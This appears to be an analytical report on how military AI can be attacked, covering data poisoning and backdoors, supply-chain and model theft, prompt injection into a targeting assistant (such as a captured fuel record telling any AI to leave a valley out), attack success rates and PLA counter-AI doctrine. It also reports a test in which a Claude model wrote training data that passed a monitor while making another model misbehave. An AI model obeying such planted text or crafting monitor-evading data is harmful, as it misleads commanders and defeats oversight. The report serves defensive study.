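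Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. They took a small network that could read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and were all labelled as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network misread only 9.8% of them as 7. When they repeated the training with 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 added, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

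Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the clean images provide a contrast. In the poisoned images, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so either the patch or the digit could explain the label 7. The clean images showed the same digits with their proper labels, which left the patch as the explanation. The network then also labeled patched digits as 7 when the researchers had never poisoned those digits. The team found similar effects in two small language models. No amount of clean data produced the effect when there were too few poisoned examples.

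A batch of data can therefore look harmless when developers test it alone but create a backdoor once they mix it with other data. It is unknown how far this applies to large models, because the researchers used small ones and mostly adjusted them only lightly. The backdoor also appeared only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. A military developer would probably meet that condition without trying, since a large collection of clean launcher photographs would resemble a few poisoned ones.

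Screening the data for harmful content does not fully solve the problem either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor but make a small research model behave badly. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. It could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker usually could not do, and the monitor resembled only one of Anthropic's several defences. The test still shows that a screen can pass harmful data if an attacker can try often enough.

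Filters on training data can fail even when nobody has attacked the data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted habits in a version of Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date. Some of these habits came largely from the model that had written the example answers in the training data. For certain small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed the habit, but deleting the questions did not. A record of where data came from can therefore be useful even when the data looks fine.

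### Delivery and ordinary software attacks

Developers often adapt public models using public software. An enemy who tampers with either may not need to enter a military network. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files used a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code as the file loads, and more such models turned up in early 2025. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software index under the name "torchtriton", the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. The installer gave priority to the public index, so some developers received the attackers' version, which collected and sent out usernames and files.

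These are ordinary software supply-chain attacks that reach their victims through AI tools. An attacker who gains access to a computer this way could steal the model, alter it or shut the whole system down. Defenders know how to find malicious code, delete it and install a clean version. A backdoor in the model's parameters is harder to remove, because the behaviour depends on many numbers that look like all the others. To be confident that it is gone, developers usually have to retrain the model on data they trust, and they may not know which data to trust.

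Attackers can exploit even the step that prepares a model for delivery. To fit a model onto a drone's small computer, engineers round its parameters, for instance from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Researchers have built models that behave normally until this rounding triggers a fault. Testers who checked only the full-size model would miss the fault, so they should test the rounded version that the drone will carry.

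### Stealing the model and its secrets

Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its secrets, by querying it. For a linear model like the earlier one with 10,000 pixels, this takes only simple algebra. Anyone who sees the exact score, s, can recover the total, ln(s/(1 − s)). An attacker can find any constant the model adds to the total by submitting a black picture, and each pixel's weight by submitting a picture with only that pixel bright, so 10,001 queries are enough to copy the whole model. Real recognition models are not linear. To copy one, an attacker would train a substitute on its answers, and the copy would be approximate.

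The Modern War Institute article suggests that an enemy could query a targeting model by sending out different vehicles and watching which ones provoke a response. In the launcher hunt, this would be slow and expensive. The enemy would see only whether a strike came, not the model's score, and the officer might have held fire for reasons unrelated to the model. The enemy might learn roughly what the headquarters treats as a threat, but it could hardly make a good copy of the model.

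Commercial language models are much more exposed because many people can query them. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can extract the logic of the public models beneath the Pentagon's systems without breaching the systems themselves. A rival might use the resulting copy to catch up or to look for weaknesses in the original.

An enemy that steals the file holding a model's parameters, also called weights, gets an exact copy of the model without having to query it. It could take the file from a captured drone or from a server. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) reports a data breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. A breach of a platform like this could expose the models stored on it.

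Stealing a model makes deception easier because the enemy can test disguises on it before using them. Knowing the parameters gave the attacker only a modest advantage in the RAND experiment, but a launcher crew could gain more. The crew could photograph its truck under 50 arrangements of netting, run the pictures through the stolen model and choose the arrangement with the lowest score. Without the model, it would have to try each arrangement under the headquarters' drones and guess the result. The headquarters would see no sign of the tests on the stolen model. Retraining the original makes the stolen copy a less accurate guide to it, but a disguise that fools the old version may also fool the new one.

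An attacker can also use a model to learn about its training data. Models tend to give higher scores to pictures they trained on than to new ones, so an attacker can guess whether a particular picture was in the training data. In 2015, researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. In a military setting, an enemy could discover which of its own secrets are out. If the headquarters trained its model on classified photographs of the enemy's new launcher, an enemy who obtained the model could test it on pictures of that launcher. A confident, specific label would suggest that somebody had already photographed the launcher, though the enemy would have to rule out the possibility that it just resembled an older type.

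### Provenance records and other defences

A provenance record for training data lists who took each picture, where and when, who labelled it, and any later changes. A similar record for a model lists its training data and the public model it started from. Hershkovitz recommends that government agencies require such records early in a dataset's development as well as at deployment. The records are most useful after something goes wrong. If investigators discover that one labeller worked for the enemy, developers can remove the pictures that person labelled and retrain the model. Without a record, they might have to throw out the whole collection.

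Provenance does not directly stop the painted-mark trick, because the headquarters' own drone took the photographs, an honest analyst labelled them correctly, and every entry in the record is true. But the record includes dates and places, so developers can test for the trick by trying the model on photographs from before the mark appeared. If recall falls from 95% to 40%, the model has learned something other than the shape of a launcher.

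Digital signatures and checksums reveal any change to a file, so they work well against an enemy who swaps or edits the model during delivery. They prove that the file is the one the developers signed, but not that its training data was clean. Loading unfamiliar models on an isolated computer protects against malicious code but does little about a backdoor, which may stay inactive throughout testing.

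Hershkovitz thinks current methods for detecting poisoned data and repairing poisoned models are weak, and advises commanders to assume that some poisoning will occur. That is a sensible basis for planning, but as Souly and colleagues note, the attacker has to choose its poisoned data first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. An enemy preparing for a war several years away must also guess which data the developers will use, and hope that they do not replace the model with a clean one before the war starts.

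Defences against theft make a model less useful. The headquarters can restrict who sees the scores and limit the number of queries, but the staff need the scores to rank targets. It can also keep strict account of every drone that carries a model, but a drone that searches behind enemy lines will sometimes come down there.

### Data corruption as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that using AI to analyze large amounts of data makes data corruption a viable military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian data. They cite the technology's wide adoption by armed forces. The United States uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. The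 more an opponent relies on data to choose targets, the more an attacker can gain by corrupting that data.

Some military lawyers already recommend poisoning adversaries' training data. Conti, giving a personal view, wants the United States to do it covertly, in peacetime if necessary. He expects modest results, writing that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". He also warns that adversaries could do the same to the United States, which relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Evidence that poisoning has worked in war is harder to find. None of Hershkovitz's four main cases involves a military system. They are the Pravda Network, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, the manipulation of public web datasets, and a study of a medical model.

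Conti would limit harm to civilians by targeting purely military models and using triggers that occur only in military situations. Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, doubts that the effects would stay contained. He points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that civilian and military systems share and reuse the same datasets, so poisoned data could spread to infrastructure or humanitarian work and might be impossible to remove completely. Conti's limits are plausible for a private archive of tank photographs, but not for public sources such as Wikipedia, where an attacker cannot know who will train on the text. An analyst who checked a model's answer against the same corrupted article would also miss the error, because the two would agree.

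According to White, the law gives civilians little protection from data poisoning. The law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict exists, most poisoning would happen before then, and human rights law covers it only partly. Lawyers also disagree about whether data can be a lawful target. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that some data can be, such as a digital weapons log. It finds the case harder for civilian data with a military use, such as a commercial database that an adversary uses to target soldiers and their families.

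Sherman (2026) writes that US Central Command has received reports of an adversary, probably Iran, using commercial location data to track and target American forces in the Middle East. A force under that threat would have good reason to flood the commercial data market with false locations, which would also reach the businesses and public agencies that buy the same data.

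## Attacks on language models that advise commanders

A language model with clean training data and well-guarded parameters is still vulnerable to attack through the text it reads during use. The assistant in the launcher hunt reads patrol reports, intercepted messages, captured papers and web pages, and the enemy can write some of that material.

### How the assistant produces its advice

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. By itself it has only what it learned in training, so other software must supply the day's reports. When the analyst asks where the launchers probably are, a search program picks the reports that seem closest in meaning to the question, perhaps 30 of the 5,000 stored. The software joins these reports, the developers' standing instructions and the analyst's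 question into one long text. The model continues that text with a summary and a ranked list.

Some assistants can also act by using tools, such as a map search or a program that assigns drones. Developers describe the tools to the model. When the model's output contains a correctly written request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers call a model that works in this loop an agent.

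The IAPS memo gives an invented example of such a system being used to choose targets. Agents combine intercepted conversations, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. The analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system matches available aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already nearby. Each step builds on the previous one, so a mistake in the first summary can affect the choice of munition.

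### Military use in 2026

The best-known system of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That figure does not show how many of the targets the AI found, or how many were correct. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), so a fault in it now matters more.

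The language models inside Maven have changed. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a classified American cloud began hosting Anthropic's Claude in November 2024. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. A month later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, were less sure that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Officials have said little publicly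 about which documents these models read or which tools they can use.

### Instructions hidden in reports

Prompt injection is text placed in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose a patrol finds a folder in an abandoned enemy vehicle and scans it into the data store. One page looks like a fuel record but contains an instruction for any AI system to leave a certain valley out of its summary. When an analyst asks about launchers, the search program retrieves the page, and if the attack works, the model leaves the valley out of its answer.

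If the enemy knows that the headquarters is intercepting its messages, it can put the same kind of line in one of them. It can also put one on a public web page, which is probably the easiest route. In its September 2026 safety report on the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarises it. A captured folder, by contrast, reaches only one headquarters, and a person handles it first.

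Well-designed database software keeps commands and data apart, so a customer's name cannot act as a command. A language model has no such barrier, because the standing instructions, the analyst's question and the fuel record all arrive as one series of tokens and the same parameters process all of them. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to follow instructions in some parts and treat the others only as information. This training produces a strong tendency but no guarantee, and attackers look for wording that overcomes it.

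This is harder for an intelligence assistant, because its job requires it to pay attention to orders in the documents it reads. The analyst wants to know about an enemy order to move at dawn, so the model has to report that order without obeying the line in the fuel record.

Attacks through outside material are harder to stop than attacks typed into a chat. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 showed this difference, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The company has also admitted that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

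### How often prompt injection works

Success rates in published tests run from under 1% to over 90%, largely because the testers gave their attackers very different advantages.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no clue in its final answer to the user. Participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually would not have. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models by planting prepared attacks in the files and program outputs they encountered during 40 long computing tasks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests on agents doing legal work.

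Anthropic's report covers two tests by the security company Gray Swan. One used 1,804 attacks, taken from public competitions, that had worked well across different models. The other used Shade, attack software that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test.

| Test | Attacker's advantages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Saw the conversation and could keep trying | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
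| Nguyen and colleagues | Prepared attacks, no adjustment | 3.2% to 41.9% of runs, depending on the model |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, legal work | Planted text in the agent's material | 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 58.1% for GPT-5.4 |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | Up to 15 tries | 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 24% to 53% for most rivals |
| Stronger version of Shade | Trained on the test scenarios, 200 tries at each | 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1, or 13% with extra screening |

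Repeated tries help an attacker, but less than they would if each try were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 tries would succeed 99% of the time. The model evidently resists almost every attack in some situations and fails after a few tries in others.

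Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker can see how the model responds. *IterInject* (2026) tested four Chinese models on 248 cases each. The starting text worked in 19 of the 992 cases (2%). When software revised the text based on each model's response, the total rose to 635 (64%), and the successful attacks took three tries on average.

An enemy cannot see how the headquarters' assistant responds to a fuel record, but it can practise on the public version of the same commercial model, or on a stolen copy, and plant only the text that worked best. The military version will have different standing instructions and perhaps different training, so some of that text would not work as well on it. A prepared enemy would therefore probably do better than the fixed attacks in the table and worse than Shade, but the gap between those two is wide.

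The choice of model also makes a large difference, and the Pentagon has moved Maven away from the family that did best in Gray Swan's tests. This does not prove that Maven is now easier to attack, because Anthropic published the comparison while in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and Gray Swan tested the public versions of the rival models. Newer models may also do better. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

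The legal tests are closer to the work of a commander's assistant than the coding tests are. Planted text made some agents leave out a judge's documented conflicts of interest up to 87.5% of the time. Leaving a brigade's launchers out of a summary is much the same task. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attacker had to make an assistant mark an urgent email as read and omit it from the summary. But email may be a less effective route than others. *LivePI* (2026) measured success rates of 2% to 20% for injection through email.

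An attack can help the attacker without taking control of the model. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) examined a model that could only choose from a fixed list of actions. When the model started with a clear preference and the malicious text was inside a longer document, only one of 468 attacks changed the choice. Attacks shifted the model's probabilities more often than they changed its decision. A small shift may be enough to change the order of a ranked list. If the assistant scores one valley 0.62 and another 0.58, adding 0.05 to the lower score reverses their order, and the drones search the wrong valley first.

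### False reports and wasted computing time

The enemy can also plant ordinary lies. A false report contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions has nothing to find.

Suppose the headquarters sees a 20% chance that the launchers are in the northern forest, or odds of 1 to 4. Four reports then place them there, each three times as likely to appear if the launchers are in the forest as if they are not. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three, so together they multiply the odds by 81 and raise the probability to 95%. If all four repeat one rumour, they count as a single report, and the probability is 43%. If the enemy started the rumour, the reports provide no evidence, and the probability stays at 20%.

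Intelligence staffs dealt with planted reports long before AI, but a language model can make them harder to spot. Its summary may describe four posts with identical wording as "several local sources", leaving out the repetition that would have made an analyst suspicious. The Pravda Network's articles, which could corrupt a model's training, could also reach an assistant directly through a web search. It is hard to say how far planted reports would shift a current model's summary, since tests of prompt injection measure whether models follow injected instructions, not whether false statements change their answers.

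Some inputs, called sponge examples, waste the assistant's computing time. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) lists them among the threats to defence AI but gives no measurements. They could work partly because a standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the comparisons. A model that reasons step by step may also write thousands of tokens about a confusing document before it answers.

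If the assistant spends 30 seconds on an ordinary report and receives 100 an hour, it is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. Ten planted documents an hour that take five minutes each would add another 50 minutes. The assistant would fall 40 minutes further behind every hour, so after the first hour a new report would wait longer than the 25 minutes a launcher crew needs to fire and leave. This is an attack on the AI itself, because the assistant stops giving timely answers while the computers and links still run.

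More computing power would help, but it is scarce. Harper quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as calling computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because classified work needs secure machines. A time limit for each document takes fewer resources, but it would also cut off some long, genuine reports, so the software should list the documents it did not finish.

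### Automation bias and the human check

Armed forces often say that the human decision-maker is the safeguard against bad advice from a model. IAPS says the presumption that these systems preserve human judgment is flawed, partly because people tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, which is known as automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured this tendency in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, and some also had a computer that flagged events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the computer was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it missed 41% of such events, compared with 3% for students with only the gauges. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted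 it.

If the 65% rate held in the launcher hunt, the officer would stop about a third of the assistant's bad recommendations, so an injection that fooled the assistant 10% of the time would still lead to a wrong decision 6.5% of the time. The human check is worth having but is not sufficient.

Officers may do better than the students, who had little training and little at stake. But the students' task was easier in one respect, because the gauges were in plain view and nobody had tampered with them. An officer might have to search through dozens of reports, some of them planted. Experience does not remove the problem, since related experiments found the same kinds of error among professional airline pilots.

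In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with the help of advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much (automation bias), and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make new Maven users more trusting without making them more careful.

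Cases from war are harder to interpret. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) argues that commanders trust automated tools more than their proven reliability justifies, and lists incidents that harmed civilians. It attributes one of these, the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, to a targeting system that transmitted the wrong coordinates, which is a different failure from a person accepting a model's advice.

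The pace of operations probably doesn't rule out careful checks, because many teams can work at once. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means about 340 a day. Reviewing each for an hour would take about 340 hours of work a day, which 43 analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. A force with 100,000 Maven users probably has enough analysts for this. The main difficulty is checking an individual target that will be gone in 25 minutes.

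Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' activity logs are usually too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so an attack stays hidden if the final answer looks normal. Staff may not learn of failed attacks either, because no model openly refused in more than 1% of runs in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Separating sources, limiting permissions and showing the evidence

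Developers can tell a model more firmly to distrust what it reads. On a set of cases where attacks worked especially well, Nguyen and colleagues lowered the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% with stricter written instructions, although some models then did their intended tasks less well. Separate safety filters designed for chat left the rate at about 44%.

A stronger separation uses two models. One reads the untrusted documents but can only fill in a form with a place, a time, a vehicle type and a source. The other writes the advice and sees only the forms. This would keep the line in the fuel record away from the model that ranks the targets. False places and times could still get through, and the forms would leave out details that an analyst might want. A business could keep its assistant away from strangers' documents, but a headquarters needs the enemy's documents because they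 may be its best source.

Limited permissions reduce what a successful injection can do. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini in August. One official complained to DefenseScoop about being unable to build agents on the portal or connect it to an inbox, and said that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. Those restrictions also limit what an injected instruction could do, but they may not last, since a military task force was already training sailors to build AI agents in July.

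In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without extra safeguards. None succeeded in the 110 scenarios once Anthropic added a filter for incoming text and a program that blocks dangerous actions. These safeguards would protect an assistant that only gives advice less well, because misleading advice involves no dangerous action to block.

Backup models need the same protection as the main model. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by the stronger version of Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A headquarters that falls back on a smaller local model should therefore test that model against prompt injection too.

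Results from a simulated targeting experiment support showing people the original evidence. In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared aids that organised information with aids that recommended a decision. When a mostly reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if the aid recommended decisions. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable advice to let users inspect the raw data. The study had only 18 participants, but its task resembled the officer's.

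Sources listed beside the advice show only what the assistant used, so the display should also include reports that the search program retrieved but that were left out of the summary. It should show the exact text the model received, because an attacker can hide words that a person would not see on the page. Reading all 30 reports would take up much of the time the assistant saves, so the staff might do it only for the most serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

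A headquarters could also ask two different models and investigate when they disagree. Michael already wants the Pentagon to use several models, mainly so that it doesn't depend on one that falls behind. But Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so one planted document might mislead both models. Sending a drone to photograph the missing valley would be a more independent check.

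## How target systems analysis finds the weak points around an AI system

An enemy that cannot fool the headquarters' models can still stop them from working by attacking the drones, radio link, computers and power supply they depend on. These are ordinary military targets, and the enemy can choose among them using target systems analysis, a method that is not specific to AI. American doctrine illustrates it with air defences and with ballistic missile forces, whose components include launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links and roads. The enemy's staff can analyse the headquarters' launcher hunt in the same way that the headquarters would analyse the enemy's launcher force.

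### Dividing the search into parts

The analysis begins with the commander's objective, because a part that is vital for one purpose may be irrelevant to another. Suppose the enemy plans a six-hour missile offensive tomorrow morning and wants its launchers to survive. It needs to stop the search for them during those six hours, but it doesn't need to destroy the headquarters or the model. If it wanted to weaken the headquarters over several years, the developers who update the model would matter more than the radio link.

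The target system here is the opponent's launcher hunt. The staff then divides it into components, which are groups of things that do similar work, such as sensing, communicating, computing, deciding or supplying. Each component contains individual targets, such as one computing site, and each target has elements, such as the site's cooling equipment.

Next, the staff works out what each part needs to function. The model needs a computer, the computer needs power and cooling, and the officer needs the analyst's findings. Several parts may depend, directly or indirectly, on one thing that looked unimportant on its own.

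### Which losses stop the search

Suppose the headquarters uses two groups of drones as sensors, and each group works 90% of the time. A single radio link, which works 95% of the time, carries their pictures to two computing sites. Each site works 90% of the time when it has power, but both draw on the same power feed, which works 95% of the time. One sensor and one site are enough to keep the search running.

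If breakdowns are independent, both sensors are down 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so at least one works 99% of the time. The same is true of the two sites. The search's availability, meaning the share of the time it is running, comes from multiplying the figures for sensors, link, sites and power:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.885

If the enemy destroys one site, the third figure drops from 0.99 to 0.90. If it cuts the link or the power feed, one of the figures becomes zero, and so does the result.

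| What the enemy removes | Availability left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.885 |
| One sensor | 0.804 |
| One computing site | 0.804 |
| The radio link | 0 |
| The shared power feed | 0 |

An enemy cares about what stops when a part is gone. If the headquarters relied on a maintenance log, it would wrongly pick the sites as the weak part, because they break down by themselves twice as often as the power feed.

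The second computing site is an example of false redundancy because it protects the headquarters against a fault inside the first site but not against a power cut. Adding a third site on the same power feed would raise availability only from 0.885 to 0.893, and cutting the feed would still stop the search. Giving the second site its own feed would raise peacetime availability only to 0.921, but losing either feed would then leave availability at 0.804 instead of zero. With a second radio link as well, availability would be 0.967, and no single loss would bring it below 0.844. The two links would have to be fully separate, since two radios on one mast would be another case of false redundancy.

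Availability does not show how much the search achieves while it is running. Suppose each group of drones watches half the ground, and either site can process all the pictures. With everything working, the headquarters finds 15 launchers. Allowing for breakdowns, it finds about 12 on average. Losing a site lowers this average to about 11, but losing a group of drones lowers it to 6 because it leaves half the ground unwatched. The two losses have the same effect on availability, but the enemy would much rather destroy a group of drones.

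The calculation also leaves out people. If only one officer can order strikes, that post is another single point of failure.

### Repair times and ranking

American doctrine judges a target by its criticality, which is how much it contributes to the system, and its vulnerability, which is how susceptible it is to damage or disruption. Criticality depends partly on time. Disrupting a target may have no effect until stocks run out, and the effect ends once the other side repairs the damage or finds a substitute. Invented figures can illustrate how the enemy's staff could compare four targets for its six-hour offensive.

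| What the enemy disrupts | Delay before the search suffers | Time from attack to repair | Search time lost in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | None | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Shared power feed | 30 minutes, on batteries | 8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Drone fuel store | 12 hours, on fuel already issued | 2 days | None |
| Centre that retrains the model | Weeks | Months | None |

The retraining centre is the target most closely connected with AI, but striking it would not help the offensive, because the headquarters' own copy of the model would keep running. A headquarters that ran its model in a distant data centre would be more exposed.

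Vulnerability depends on such things as reserves, mobility, camouflage and air defences. Suppose the power feed is well guarded, so an attack on it has a 30% chance of success, while an attack on the radio link has a 90% chance. One attack on the feed gains the enemy 1.65 hours on average, compared with 0.9 hours for the link. But if the enemy can attack the link every hour, six attacks gain it 5.4 hours on average. The ranking of the two targets therefore depends on how many attacks the enemy can make.

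American staffs also check each target against the law of war and the rules of engagement before they put it on the list. A power feed that also supplies a town would raise harder questions than a military radio.

### Systems confrontation and system destruction

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have built a theory of war on similar reasoning. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018) explains it using Chinese military books, journals and newspapers. The PLA sees modern war as "systems confrontation", a clash between "operational systems", the networks of forces that each side assembles for a particular conflict. Its theory of how to win, "system destruction warfare", aims to paralyse the enemy's system so that its forces can no longer work together, even if most of them survive.

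The PLA drew this lesson from the American-led victories over Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. Yugoslavia's forces survived relatively intact, but the coalition had paralysed the system that made them useful. Chinese writers say that in a well-connected force 1 + 1 is more than 2, because each part makes the others more effective, but that it can be less than 2 after serious damage to one part.

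They usually divide an operational system into command, firepower, information confrontation, reconnaissance and intelligence, and support. Engstrom finds four kinds of target in their work, in rough order of importance, though the PLA still debates the order.

| Kind of target | Example in the launcher hunt |
|---|---|
| Flow of information | The radio link between the drones and the computers |
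| Essential elements, meaning capabilities such as command or reconnaissance | The ability to watch the ground or order a strike |
| Architecture, which seems to mean the physical sites behind those capabilities | The drones, computing sites and command post |
| Time sequence and tempo | The order and speed of the steps from picture to strike |

An attack on the time sequence may only need to cause a short delay. Suppose the headquarters can strike a launcher 20 minutes after a drone photographs it, and the launcher's crew needs 25 minutes from the photograph to fire and leave. At minute 15, the enemy disables the artillery battery that is about to receive the order. The staff takes three minutes to notice and ten more to assign another battery and have it fire. The shells land on empty ground at minute 28, although the model, the link and the computers all worked.

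Chinese planners are supposed to find bottlenecks by working out how much each part influences the whole system, which is close to the American idea of criticality. Freese writes in *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* that Chinese forces prefer to attack weak but vital nodes where they have an advantage. Jamming and cyberattack may be the main effort, with missiles and artillery in support. In the launcher hunt, this preference would favour attacking the radio link over a well-guarded power feed.

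American accounts of the theory agree with one another partly because they share a source. Freese cites Engstrom, and *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026), a briefing from the US National Defense University, reproduces Engstrom's four kinds of target. Freese also cites translated Chinese textbooks, so the account doesn't rest on Engstrom's reading alone, but it has less independent support than readers might infer from the number of publications.

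### Chinese writing on an opponent's AI

Chinese writers have applied this thinking to AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, which divides an opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include feeding in junk or corrupted examples and changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logic tricks to confuse a model or send it on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power are either "hard kill", meaning physical strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and links, or "soft kill", meaning flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up scarce computers. According to the article, the most reliable approach is to attack all three at once.

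Only the hard-kill attacks clearly belong to target systems analysis. Corrupted data and crafted inputs are attacks on the AI itself, and soft kill resembles the planted documents that kept the headquarters' assistant busy. The Chinese scheme sorts attacks by the ingredient they degrade, so it puts a missile strike on a data centre in the same category as a flood of false signals. This grouping helps an attacker who wants to combine attacks, but is less useful to a defender deciding whether to call an engineer or a machine-learning specialist.

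The three ingredients came from China's plans for its own AI. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) found that Chinese writers emphasised the importance of data, algorithms and computing power to "intelligent warfare", their term for a new stage of war based on AI and autonomy. The counter-AI article used the same list to identify what to attack in an opponent's AI.

The article is probably "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, which Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, list among several PLA Daily pieces on data that month. According to the *PLA Watch* summary, Kang and Li expect the United States to rely heavily on AI and recommend asymmetric ways of disrupting American algorithms and decisions. In another piece, Gao Kai describes a method much like target systems analysis, in which analysts study an enemy's strategy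 and forces step by step, measure its vulnerabilities and predict its actions with models.

Chinese writers also see that AI makes their own forces vulnerable. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The Chinese writers were mostly interested in using AI to speed up the PLA's kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. But they also worried about backdoors, cyberattack, scarce data, and commanders who know too little about AI.

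### Theory, exercises and fielded forces

The counter-AI article appeared in a newspaper column that *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* apparently also describes, under a slightly different English name. The column had run to over 70 instalments by April 2023, so one instalment shows what officers are discussing rather than what the PLA has decided. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not represent actual practice. Engstrom likewise found in 2018 that parts of the operational system were still aspirational.

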